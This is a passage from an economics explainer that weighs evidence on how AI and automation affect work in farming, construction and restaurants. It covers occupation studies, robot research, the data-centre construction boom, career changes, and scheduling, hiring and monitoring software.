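| Cuts office jobs, and those workers move into manual jobs | -3% | +3% | -6% |
| Creates building work and leaves offices alone | 0% | +3% | -3% |

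If AI cut every job by 3 percent, the estimate would be zero, so a finding of no effect can't refute the claim that AI affects every job. A large estimate can't confirm the claim either, because a boom in building work would produce one even if no office jobs were lost. Massenkoff and McCrory write that they would not blame AI if unemployment rose equally for all workers, because AI still leaves many tasks untouched. They assume this rather than show it, though the assumption is reasonable for dishwashing.

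The Yale Budget Lab instead tracked how quickly the mix of occupations in the economy is changing, and had found nothing unusual by October 2025. This test would also not detect the same percentage fall in employment in every occupation, because the mix would stay the same.

### Danish workers in the same occupations

For a 2025 working paper now titled *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers, in late 2023 and 2024. They linked the answers to government records of pay and hours, then compared people whose employers encouraged chatbot use with people in similar jobs whose employers did not. This avoided using manual workers for comparison.

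A study of 25,000 workers found no measurable change in pay or hours, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption*. Its 2025 estimates ruled out average effects larger than about 1 percent. Workers said chatbots saved them about 3 percent of their time, so employers gained little that they could pass on as higher pay or turn into job cuts.

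The surveys ended in 2024, when chatbots could do much less than they can now. The method compares accountants with one another, so it would also miss a fall in demand for all accountants. None of the 11 occupations is in farming, construction or food service, so the Danish result can't be applied to those sectors.

### The claim that service workers lost a quarter of their pay growth

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) estimates that AI has held down pay instead of cutting jobs. Edlich and Slok compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025 and report that pay after inflation grew 6.7 percent less in the most exposed jobs after 2023, and 24.3 percent less for service workers. They put the total loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers. Press coverage such as Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) stressed that low earners had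 lost the most.

The claim comes from economists at Apollo Global Management, an investment firm that may trade on its view of the economy. That is a reason to check the claim, and the check does not support the service figure.

Only 11 of the 321 occupations reach the paper's cut-off for high exposure, an observed exposure of at least 0.5. One of them, medical transcriptionists, who type up doctors' notes, belongs to the service group and makes up about 0.03 percent of workers. Edlich and Slok cite concierges and police officers as service workers, but those occupations score 0.19 and 0.12, which puts them in the comparison group. On this reading, the 24.3 percent describes medical transcriptionists.

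The paper may also present its figures incorrectly. It gives an estimate for blue-collar workers, but no blue-collar occupation in its appendix scores above 0.12, so there was no exposed blue-collar group to compare. The most likely explanation is that the breakdowns used the exposure score itself instead of the cut-off. If so, 24.3 percent is the predicted loss for a service job in which AI did every task, and the predicted loss for a restaurant host, with a score of 0.07, would be about 1.7 percent.

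The 6.7 percent figure also depends heavily on the cut-off. It falls to 1.9 percent with a cut-off of 0.4, and to 1.7 percent, which is not statistically significant, with a cut-off of 0.6. The main result is more than three times as large as either of these, although Edlich and Slok describe it as lying between them.

Customer service representatives make up almost half of the 5.8 million workers said to be affected. According to the paper's appendix, their real pay rose by 2.6 percent between 2022 and 2024, compared with an average of 0.4 percent for all 321 occupations. Average real pay across the 11 exposed occupations, weighted by number of workers, rose by about 0.8 percent. Computer programmers' real pay fell by 6.1 percent. The paper provides fair evidence that programmers' pay has weakened, but almost none about the pay of cooks or waiters.

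### Factory robots and jobs

Economists have studied robots for much longer than chatbots and still disagree about their effects. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared local areas of the United States between 1990 and 2007. Areas with more car and electronics factories received more robots. Local booms and slumps could also have affected how many robots firms bought, so the researchers used the spread of robots in the same industries in Europe to isolate the adoption that came from better technology.

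One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.39 percentage points, and wages by 0.77 percent, relative to other areas. The estimated national effects are about half as large, at 0.2 points and 0.42 percent, because other areas gain from cheaper goods. This is the comparison problem again, since the areas without robots were affected too.

Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, in *Robots at Work* (2018), studied 17 countries and found that robots raised productivity without significantly reducing total employment, although low-skilled workers lost some of their share of employment. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found in 2021 that robots in Germany cut factory jobs but that new service jobs offset the losses.

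Studies disagree partly because some compare firms and others compare regions. *Robotization and occupational mobility* (Petrova, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) reports that a firm that buys robots often grows and hires while its competitors shrink. A study of firms can therefore find more jobs where a study of regions finds fewer.

Petrova and colleagues also measured effects on people who kept their jobs, which a count of jobs would miss. They used more than 18 million résumés to trace how workers moved between occupations, then estimated the expected career earnings of people in each job. One more robot per thousand workers lowered those earnings by about 1.5 percent, or $3,360. Lower wages accounted for two-thirds of the loss, and fewer moves into better-paid occupations accounted for the rest. The losses were concentrated in areas with a lot of manufacturing, and the robots were mostly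 factory machines, so the result provides little direct evidence about kitchens or building sites.

The larger falls in pay and employment that Anthropic found in robot-exposed jobs over the past 50 years are harder to interpret. The researchers scored exposure mainly by what robots can do today, almost none of which they could do in the 1970s. Imports, weaker unions and ordinary machines such as conveyor belts also hurt many of the same jobs. The comparison is good evidence that pay and employment have fallen in routine physical work, but weaker evidence that robots were the cause.

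Construction ranks first for robot exposure in Sartor and colleagues' scores, yet its payroll employment has more than doubled since the mid-1970s, growing at least as fast as American employment overall.

### Jobs, vacancies and pay in the three sectors

Edlich and Slok's appendix is more useful than their main claim because it gives government figures for individual occupations. All the changes are measured from 2022 to 2024.

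| Occupation | Observed exposure | Change in jobs | Change in real pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction supervisors | 0.03 | +11.8% | +1.4% |
| Construction labourers | 0.03 | +4.4% | +3.0% |
| Structural iron and steel workers | 0.05 | -3.1% | -0.4% |
| Crop, nursery and greenhouse workers | 0.02 | -7.9% | +2.8% |
| Food service supervisors | 0.06 | +1.5% | +2.0% |
| Restaurant hosts | 0.07 | +6.7% | +5.1% |
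| Average of 321 occupations | 0.17 | +1.5% | +0.4% |
| Computer programmers | 0.75 | -17.2% | -6.1% |

Most of the building and restaurant jobs did better than average on both employment and pay. The figures are only a rough guide to timing, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics pools three years of surveys for each estimate, and the 2024 numbers include answers from late 2021. The survey also leaves out farms themselves, so the 7.9 percent fall mainly covers crews who work for labour contractors, some of whom may have moved to farms that hire directly.

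Construction had a little under 8 million payroll jobs when ChatGPT came out and 8.37 million in October 2026, a rise of at least 5 percent. Restaurants and bars had about 12 million on both dates.

Vacancies have fallen, but the fall began before ChatGPT was released. Across the economy, openings fell from a record of about 12 million in March 2022 to a little over 7 million in 2025. In hotels and restaurants, they fell from more than 1.5 million at the end of 2021 to around a million. Much of that fall is a return to normal, because restaurants had struggled to hire enough staff when they reopened after the pandemic. Builders still report shortages of workers. The government's vacancy survey excludes farms, so there is no comparable figure for farm work.

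### The official projections

Massenkoff and McCrory compared observed exposure with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' ten-year employment projections to 2034, the set before the August 2026 release, which runs to 2035. Projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for each additional 10 points of exposure. On that trend, employment of programmers, at 75 percent exposure, would grow about 4.5 points less over the decade than employment of cooks, at zero. Massenkoff and McCrory found no such link with Eloundou and colleagues' scores of what AI could do.

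In its projections to 2034, the Bureau expected total employment to grow by about 3 percent. It expected employment to grow by about 7 percent for construction labourers and 5 percent for cooks, but to fall by about 3 percent for agricultural workers.

These numbers are weak evidence about AI. The Bureau's analysts generally assume that technology spreads at about the pace it has in the past, so their projections would miss a sudden improvement in robots. Massenkoff and McCrory note that past projections usually got the direction right but were little more accurate than extending earlier trends in a straight line.

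### Immigration, interest rates and customers

Immigration policy affects farming, construction and food service more than most sectors. About two-thirds of crop workers on American farms were born abroad, and around four in ten lack legal authorization to work. Immigrants make up about a third of construction tradespeople. In AGC's 2025 survey, 28 percent of firms said that immigration enforcement had affected them directly or indirectly in the previous six months. When a builder loses a drywall crew to enforcement, employment falls for reasons unrelated to automation.

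Interest rates affect construction most because clients borrow to build. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised its main rate from near zero in March 2022 to above 5 percent in mid-2023 and began cutting it in September 2024. Construction employment still grew, helped by factory building and public works, but it might have grown faster with cheaper loans.

Comparing several figures can help to tell these causes apart. If machines replace cooks, restaurants should have fewer cooks and fewer vacancies, and cooks' pay should weaken. If immigration enforcement removes cooks, their number should also fall, but vacancies and pay should rise. If customers eat out less, jobs, vacancies and pay should change in the same way as if machines replaced cooks, so a researcher would also need sales figures, which should not fall if machines are doing the cooking.

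## How AI affects workers who do not use it

AI can change the work, competition, customers or hours of people who do not use it. An electrician may get work building a data centre. A student may give up computing because of AI and train as a plumber, adding to the competition for other plumbers. A café may lose lunch customers because AI has led a nearby accounting firm to stop hiring. Software may also set the hours of the café's cook. This is the loosest of the four meanings of the claim that AI affects every job. The evidence is good for data centres and for management software, though much of that software isn't AI. It is weak for career changes and weakest for lost customers.

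### Data centres and the building trades

When a technology company needs more computing power, it pays a contractor to build a data center, and the contractor hires other firms to install the power supply and cooling. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry guide that puts this equipment at 53 percent of construction costs. Electricians and pipefitters therefore do much more of the work than they would on a warehouse of the same size.

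US spending on data centre construction reached an annual rate of $105 billion in October 2026, up from $1.6 billion in January 2014, according to *Data center boom stays red-hot* (Peck, 2026). It passed spending on offices in April 2025. Total US construction spending is a little over $2 trillion a year, so data centres account for about 5 percent. If they used as many workers per dollar as other construction, they would employ around 400,000 people. The true number is surely lower, because so much of the money buys generators, transformers and chillers.

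Construction jobs and pay have grown faster than average. Employment rose 1.3 percent and hourly pay 4.3 percent in the year to September, and unemployment among construction workers fell to 3.5 percent (Associated General Contractors of America, *Contractors Add 11,000 Jobs in September, Construction Unemployment Rate Drops to 3.5%*, 2026). Private-sector pay rose 3.0 percent in the year to November, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose monthly figures imply that total employment grew by about half a percent.

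Besides data centres, a shortage of workers could be pushing up pay. The same trade association describes a sharp fall in jobseekers with construction experience, and immigration enforcement would also raise pay by removing workers. Electrical contractors, the firms with the most to gain from data centres, employed 1.119 million people in December 2025, only 1.4 percent more than a year earlier, according to YCharts' *US Construction, Electrical Contractors Employees*. That could mean demand grew modestly or firms couldn't find more electricians.

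The most dramatic reports of higher pay are anecdotes. Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026) relays a CNBC report that electricians in Abilene, Texas, were moving to sites that paid at least three times as much. Nobody has shown that such offers are common. Estimates of the labor shortage come mostly from interested parties. According to Fortune (2026), the trade group Associated Builders and Contractors estimated that the industry needed 349,000 new workers in 2026 and would need 456,000 in 2027, but those numbers cover all construction. In Fore's *Google data center lead says ‘hundreds of thousands’ of skilled trade jobs* (2026), a Google executive says that hundreds of thousands of trade jobs are open, but Google needs people to fill them.

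### Builders outside the boom

Most building firms have no part in the data-centre boom. Contractors' backlog, the work they have signed for but not yet done, stopped growing in October 2026. *Construction backlog growth streak snapped in October* (Obando, 2026) quotes the economist Anirban Basu, who blamed worse prospects among the 88 percent of contractors without a data-centre contract. *One-Half of Metro Areas Add Construction Jobs Over the Past 12 Months* (Associated General Contractors of America, 2026) reports that only half of US metropolitan areas gained construction jobs over the previous year. Houston added the most and Atlanta lost the most.

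Harvard economist Jason Furman found in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026) that spending on nonresidential construction other than data centres and power fell by 13 percent in a year, after adjusting for building costs. Spending fell by 22 percent on factories and by 13 percent each on offices and warehouses.

The AI boom may have caused part of that fall, even though AI does not do the work of, for example, a drywall contractor. Data centres compete with other projects for electricians, and *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026) reports that this has raised costs for homes and businesses. Furman also points to interest rates. The economy was already near full employment, so the extra spending leads the Federal Reserve to keep rates higher, which discourages people from building houses. But many factory projects from the early 2020s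 had also finished, and companies have wanted fewer offices since the pandemic.

### Furman's estimate of the effect on output

Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to compare the economy with and without the boom in data-centre spending. Companies are spending about $840 billion a year on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them, and construction accounts for about an eighth of that. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP.

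Furman assumed that the United States imports about three-quarters of that extra investment. Imported equipment, such as a server made in Taiwan, doesn't add to American output, so the extra investment directly adds only about 0.3 percent of GDP. After allowing for knock-on spending and higher interest rates, the model's final estimate is also about 0.3 percent. In the model, unemployment is 0.1 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been, which means about 170,000 fewer unemployed people.

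Rising share prices also make people who own shares in AI companies feel richer and spend more, including on restaurants and new kitchens. With the stock market included, GDP is about 0.6 percent higher and unemployment is 0.3 points lower, which means roughly 500,000 fewer unemployed people across all industries. If the construction and the share gains both disappeared, Furman estimates that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year.

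These figures are much smaller than an earlier one from Furman, who calculated in 2025 that information-processing equipment and software had accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth in the first half of that year, as Fortune (2025) reported. That calculation adds up the parts of GDP. It doesn't subtract imported equipment from the investment or account for what people would have bought or built otherwise. Furman said at the time that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would probably have helped other sectors.

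The 0.3 percent could still be too low. The economist Furman warns in *What If?* that the Fed's model tends to show small responses, partly because its equations are based on data from calm periods. Panday and Gruenwald, economists at S&P Global, estimated that US GDP was already 0.5 percent larger in the second quarter of 2025, but they also counted software, research and power construction, and they compared spending with its earlier trend.

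### What happens in the county with the data centre

Companies build data centres in counties that already have cheap land, good power supplies and growing economies, so a simple before-and-after comparison counts growth that would have happened anyway as an effect of the data centre. Three research teams have tried to correct for this.

*Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities* (Yue and Zeng, 2026) compared counties that got their first data centre with similar counties that had none. Local employment rose by 0.9 percent in three years and by about 3.5 percent in the longer run. The gain was 4.1 percent in metropolitan counties and negligible in less populous ones, which have fewer contractors and suppliers to hire.

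Alvarez and colleagues object that even similar counties may differ in ways that attract data centres. They therefore predicted each county's data-centre growth from its proximity to long-distance fibre-optic cables and the number of graduates living in its cities in 1980, combined with data-centre growth abroad, which does not depend on any one American county. By 2020, a county whose data-centre revenue rose 2.7-fold had about 7 percent more construction jobs than it would have had without that growth. The estimate for 2005 was more than eight times as large, which fits a burst of building followed by little further construction. But when the researchers compared counties only with others in the same state, the 2020 estimate fell to 0.3 percent, which is indistinguishable from zero. Their construction measure includes firms that put up buildings but not specialty trades such as electrical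 contracting, so it misses many of the workers data centres need most. Their data also end before the AI boom.

Dany Bahar and Greg Wright compared places where companies built data centres with places where they announced one and then cancelled it. According to Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, a typical county gained 100 to 200 jobs, wages didn't change and home prices rose by 2 to 5 percent. Their earlier results, which Site Selection published, showed construction jobs rising by 11 percent and wages by 3 to 4 percent. The wage gain disappeared when they added more data, so all of these local estimates could change again.

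A construction crew can be much larger than a site's permanent staff. Up to about 1,500 people work at a single active site in Virginia, according to George Mason University (2026), but only until the building is finished. An electrician who wants steady work has to follow the projects from county to county.

### People who choose hands-on work

Journalists have found young people who say AI was one of their reasons for avoiding office jobs. *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* (Yoder, 2026) describes Keon Davis, who watched ChatGPT do parts of his marketing internship and became a primary school teacher in New York instead. Trade schools around Pittsburgh also report higher enrolment and link it to students' worries about AI (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, *Trade schools see enrollment bumps as students worry about AI, job security*, 2026). These accounts are good evidence that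 AI influences some young people's career choices, but they can't show how many have changed their plans because of it.

Yoder cites a Pew Research Center poll in which 73 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 61 percent two years earlier. The payroll company ADP found that only 22 percent of people aged 27 to 39 who use AI several times a week think their jobs are safe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Job Forever* (2026).

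Enrolment figures are the best substitute for job records. The number of people aged 24 or under in registered apprenticeships, which combine paid work with classes, rose by 20 percent between 2022 and 2024. However, apprenticeships had been growing for about a decade before ChatGPT, with government funding, and many of the apprentices counted in 2024 signed up before there was much sign that AI was affecting hiring. Computer science enrolment is falling while enrolment in health courses rises, though Yoder notes that AI isn't the only cause. Yoder writes that researchers have produced little information on how many people are changing their study or career plans because of AI.

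Records of job changes don't yet show young people moving into manual work in large numbers. Massenkoff and McCrory found that the rate at which young people start jobs in occupations that AI barely affects held steady. That average could hide some movement. A few thousand extra apprentice electricians would be a lot for a small trade but wouldn't show up in a national household survey.

### Would the newcomers hold down pay?

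In theory, pay falls when more people offer to do the same work, because employers don't have to pay as much to find them. Clemens, Lewis and Postel used the braceros to test the standard prediction of how much pay rises when workers leave. Applied in reverse, that prediction gives a rough estimate that 5 percent more electricians would lower electricians' pay by about 2 percent at first, and by about half a percent after firms had expanded to use them. Construction pay is rising by more than 4 percent a year, so even the larger effect would mean a smaller raise rather than a pay cut.

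Some historical evidence suggests that weaker demand for skilled workers can hurt lower-paid workers more. Paul Beaudry, David Green and Benjamin Sand argued in 2016 that demand for highly skilled work in the United States weakened after about 2000, so graduates took less skilled jobs and pushed less educated workers into even less skilled jobs or out of work. If AI reduced demand for office workers in the same way, the effect would probably reach restaurants before building sites, because a laid-off junior analyst could start waiting tables within a week but would need four or five years of training to become an electrician.

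The effect on pay has been argued but not yet shown. Builders still report labor shortages, and stricter immigration policy over the past two years has removed workers from the trades the newcomers would join.

### When office workers spend less

Restaurants and builders depend on what other people earn. Suppose 10,000 people work in an office district and each spends $50 a week there on coffee and lunch for 48 weeks a year. That is $24 million a year, enough to support about 300 restaurant jobs if each restaurant worker brings in $80,000 of sales. If AI leads employers to stop replacing people who leave, and a tenth of the office jobs disappear, the restaurants would lose $2.4 million in sales and about 30 jobs, even though no machine has taken over the restaurant work. Builders would also lose orders as families worried about losing a salary put off projects such as a new kitchen.

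Economists have measured how jobs in one industry are linked to jobs in others, though not for AI. Enrico Moretti estimated in 2010 that each extra manufacturing job in an American city was associated with about 1.6 extra jobs in local businesses such as restaurants and shops, and each extra skilled job with about 2.5. These estimates come mostly from places that were gaining jobs, and they may not apply to places that are losing them.

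The pandemic is the nearest real test of what happens when local businesses lose office customers. Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis estimated in 2021 that the lasting shift to home working would cut spending in major city centres by 5 to 10 percent. Much of that spending moved elsewhere, since someone who works at home may buy lunch in the suburbs. Home working also helped some builders. John Mondragon and Johannes Wieland found that it accounted for more than half of the rise in American house prices between late 2019 and late 2021, because people wanted more room. AI did not cause these changes, and there is no good evidence that it is making people work from home more.

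AI would hurt restaurants this way only if it lowered office workers' total earnings, and that is not yet visible. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) describe AI's effects on the labour market so far as small and somewhat mixed. The clearest change is less hiring of people in their early twenties, who earn modest salaries. Bivens, of the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, like Furman, argues that rising AI shares have instead supported consumer spending. If Furman's estimate is right, AI has so far brought restaurants more customers than it has taken away, but the added customers own shares and can quickly stop spending if share prices fall.

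### Shifts set by software

Scheduling software starts with the same kind of sales forecast that kitchens use to decide how much to cook, which may or may not use AI. It converts the forecast into staff hours and assigns them to available workers, which computers could do long before modern AI. Suppose the forecast for a rainy Tuesday evening is 200 orders instead of 300, and the software schedules one fewer worker from 5 to 9 p.m. At $15 an hour, the restaurant saves $60 at the expense of the worker, who may hear about it only the day before.

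Daniel Schneider and Kristen Harknett have surveyed tens of thousands of hourly workers at large American retail and food chains. About two-thirds had less than two weeks' notice of their shifts, and those with unstable hours slept worse and were more distressed. In 2022, Schneider, Harknett and Joshua Choper found that workers with unstable hours were also more likely to leave their jobs. The surveys document unstable schedules well, but they don't establish how much of the instability comes from software, because managers can also cancel shifts without it.

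An experiment at the clothing chain Gap suggests that software doesn't always have this effect. In 2015 and 2016, Joan Williams, Saravanan Kesavan, Susan Lambert and their colleagues randomly chose stores to give workers steadier hours and let them swap shifts through a phone app. Median sales rose by 7 percent in those stores compared with the others. The difference doesn't measure the effect of longer notice, because Gap brought in two weeks' notice at all its US stores. Much of the instability had come from head office changing promotions and deliveries at short notice rather than from unpredictable customers, so a better forecast would do little to reduce it.

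Several American cities and the state of Oregon require large employers to give workers their schedules in advance, usually by two weeks, and to pay extra for late changes. Seattle's law made schedules more predictable and improved workers' sleep and finances, according to a 2021 study by Harknett, Schneider and Irwin. These laws apply whether a person or a program draws up the schedule. They mostly cover big chains, so they don't protect cooks in family restaurants, farm hands or roofers.

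### Software that ranks applicants

Chipotle introduced an AI hiring assistant in 2024 that chats with applicants, collects their details and books interviews with restaurant managers. The company said the assistant could cut hiring time by up to 75 percent.

Other tools assess job applicants. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that gave applicants for low-skilled service jobs an online test, which a formula turned into a green, yellow or red rating. The formula made statistical predictions from data on past hires, a simpler method than today's AI. They reported in 2018 that people hired with the test stayed about 15 percent longer, and that workers hired by managers who often overruled the ratings left sooner. In a 2025 trial, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to either an AI voice interviewer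 or a human one. Human recruiters made the final decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI got 12 percent more offers and were 17 percent more likely to still be in the job a month later.

Lower turnover is good for the employer and probably for the people hired, but it is little evidence of how the software affects the applicants it rejects. A formula trained on past hires can repeat past discrimination at every branch of a chain at once. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers, they found 18 published audits. The law lets each employer judge whether its tool is covered, so many of the others may have decided that theirs was not. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and required them to tell workers when they use it in hiring or dismissal.

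### Monitoring, effort and injuries

Restaurants have monitored staff through their tills for years. In a 2015 paper, Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to flag suspicious transactions, such as a waiter cancelling a bill after the customer has paid cash. The software looked for known patterns of theft, which doesn't need AI. The theft it could identify fell by 22 percent, only about $24 a week per restaurant, but revenue rose by about 7 percent. Waiters who could no longer steal apparently put more effort into selling.

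Working harder can also hurt people, and most of the evidence for that comes from warehouses. Amazon's scanners record how quickly each worker handles items and how long the gaps between items are. This doesn't require AI, though Amazon uses trained models elsewhere in its warehouses. A US Senate committee reported in 2024 that Amazon's warehouses had recorded over 30 percent more injuries than the industry average in 2023, and that the company's own staff had linked injuries to the pace of work. Amazon disputes the findings. The comparison with the industry average doesn't show how much of the difference is due to monitoring rather than quotas, heavy goods or more careful reporting of injuries.

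The effect of monitoring is easier to isolate among lorry drivers, because the government imposed it on nearly all of them at about the same time. Since December 2017, most American long-distance lorries have had to carry a device that records driving hours automatically, again without AI. Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller found that drivers broke the limits on working hours less often, but accidents didn't fall. Drivers for small firms were caught speeding and driving unsafely more often, probably because they tried to cover the same distance in less time.

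California has required warehouses since 2022 to tell workers their quotas, and it bans quotas that keep them from taking breaks or using the toilet. Since February 2025, employers in the European Union may not use AI to read workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Under a separate EU directive, only a human may suspend or dismiss people who work through apps, including many who deliver restaurant meals. Member states had until December 2, 2026, to put that directive into national law.
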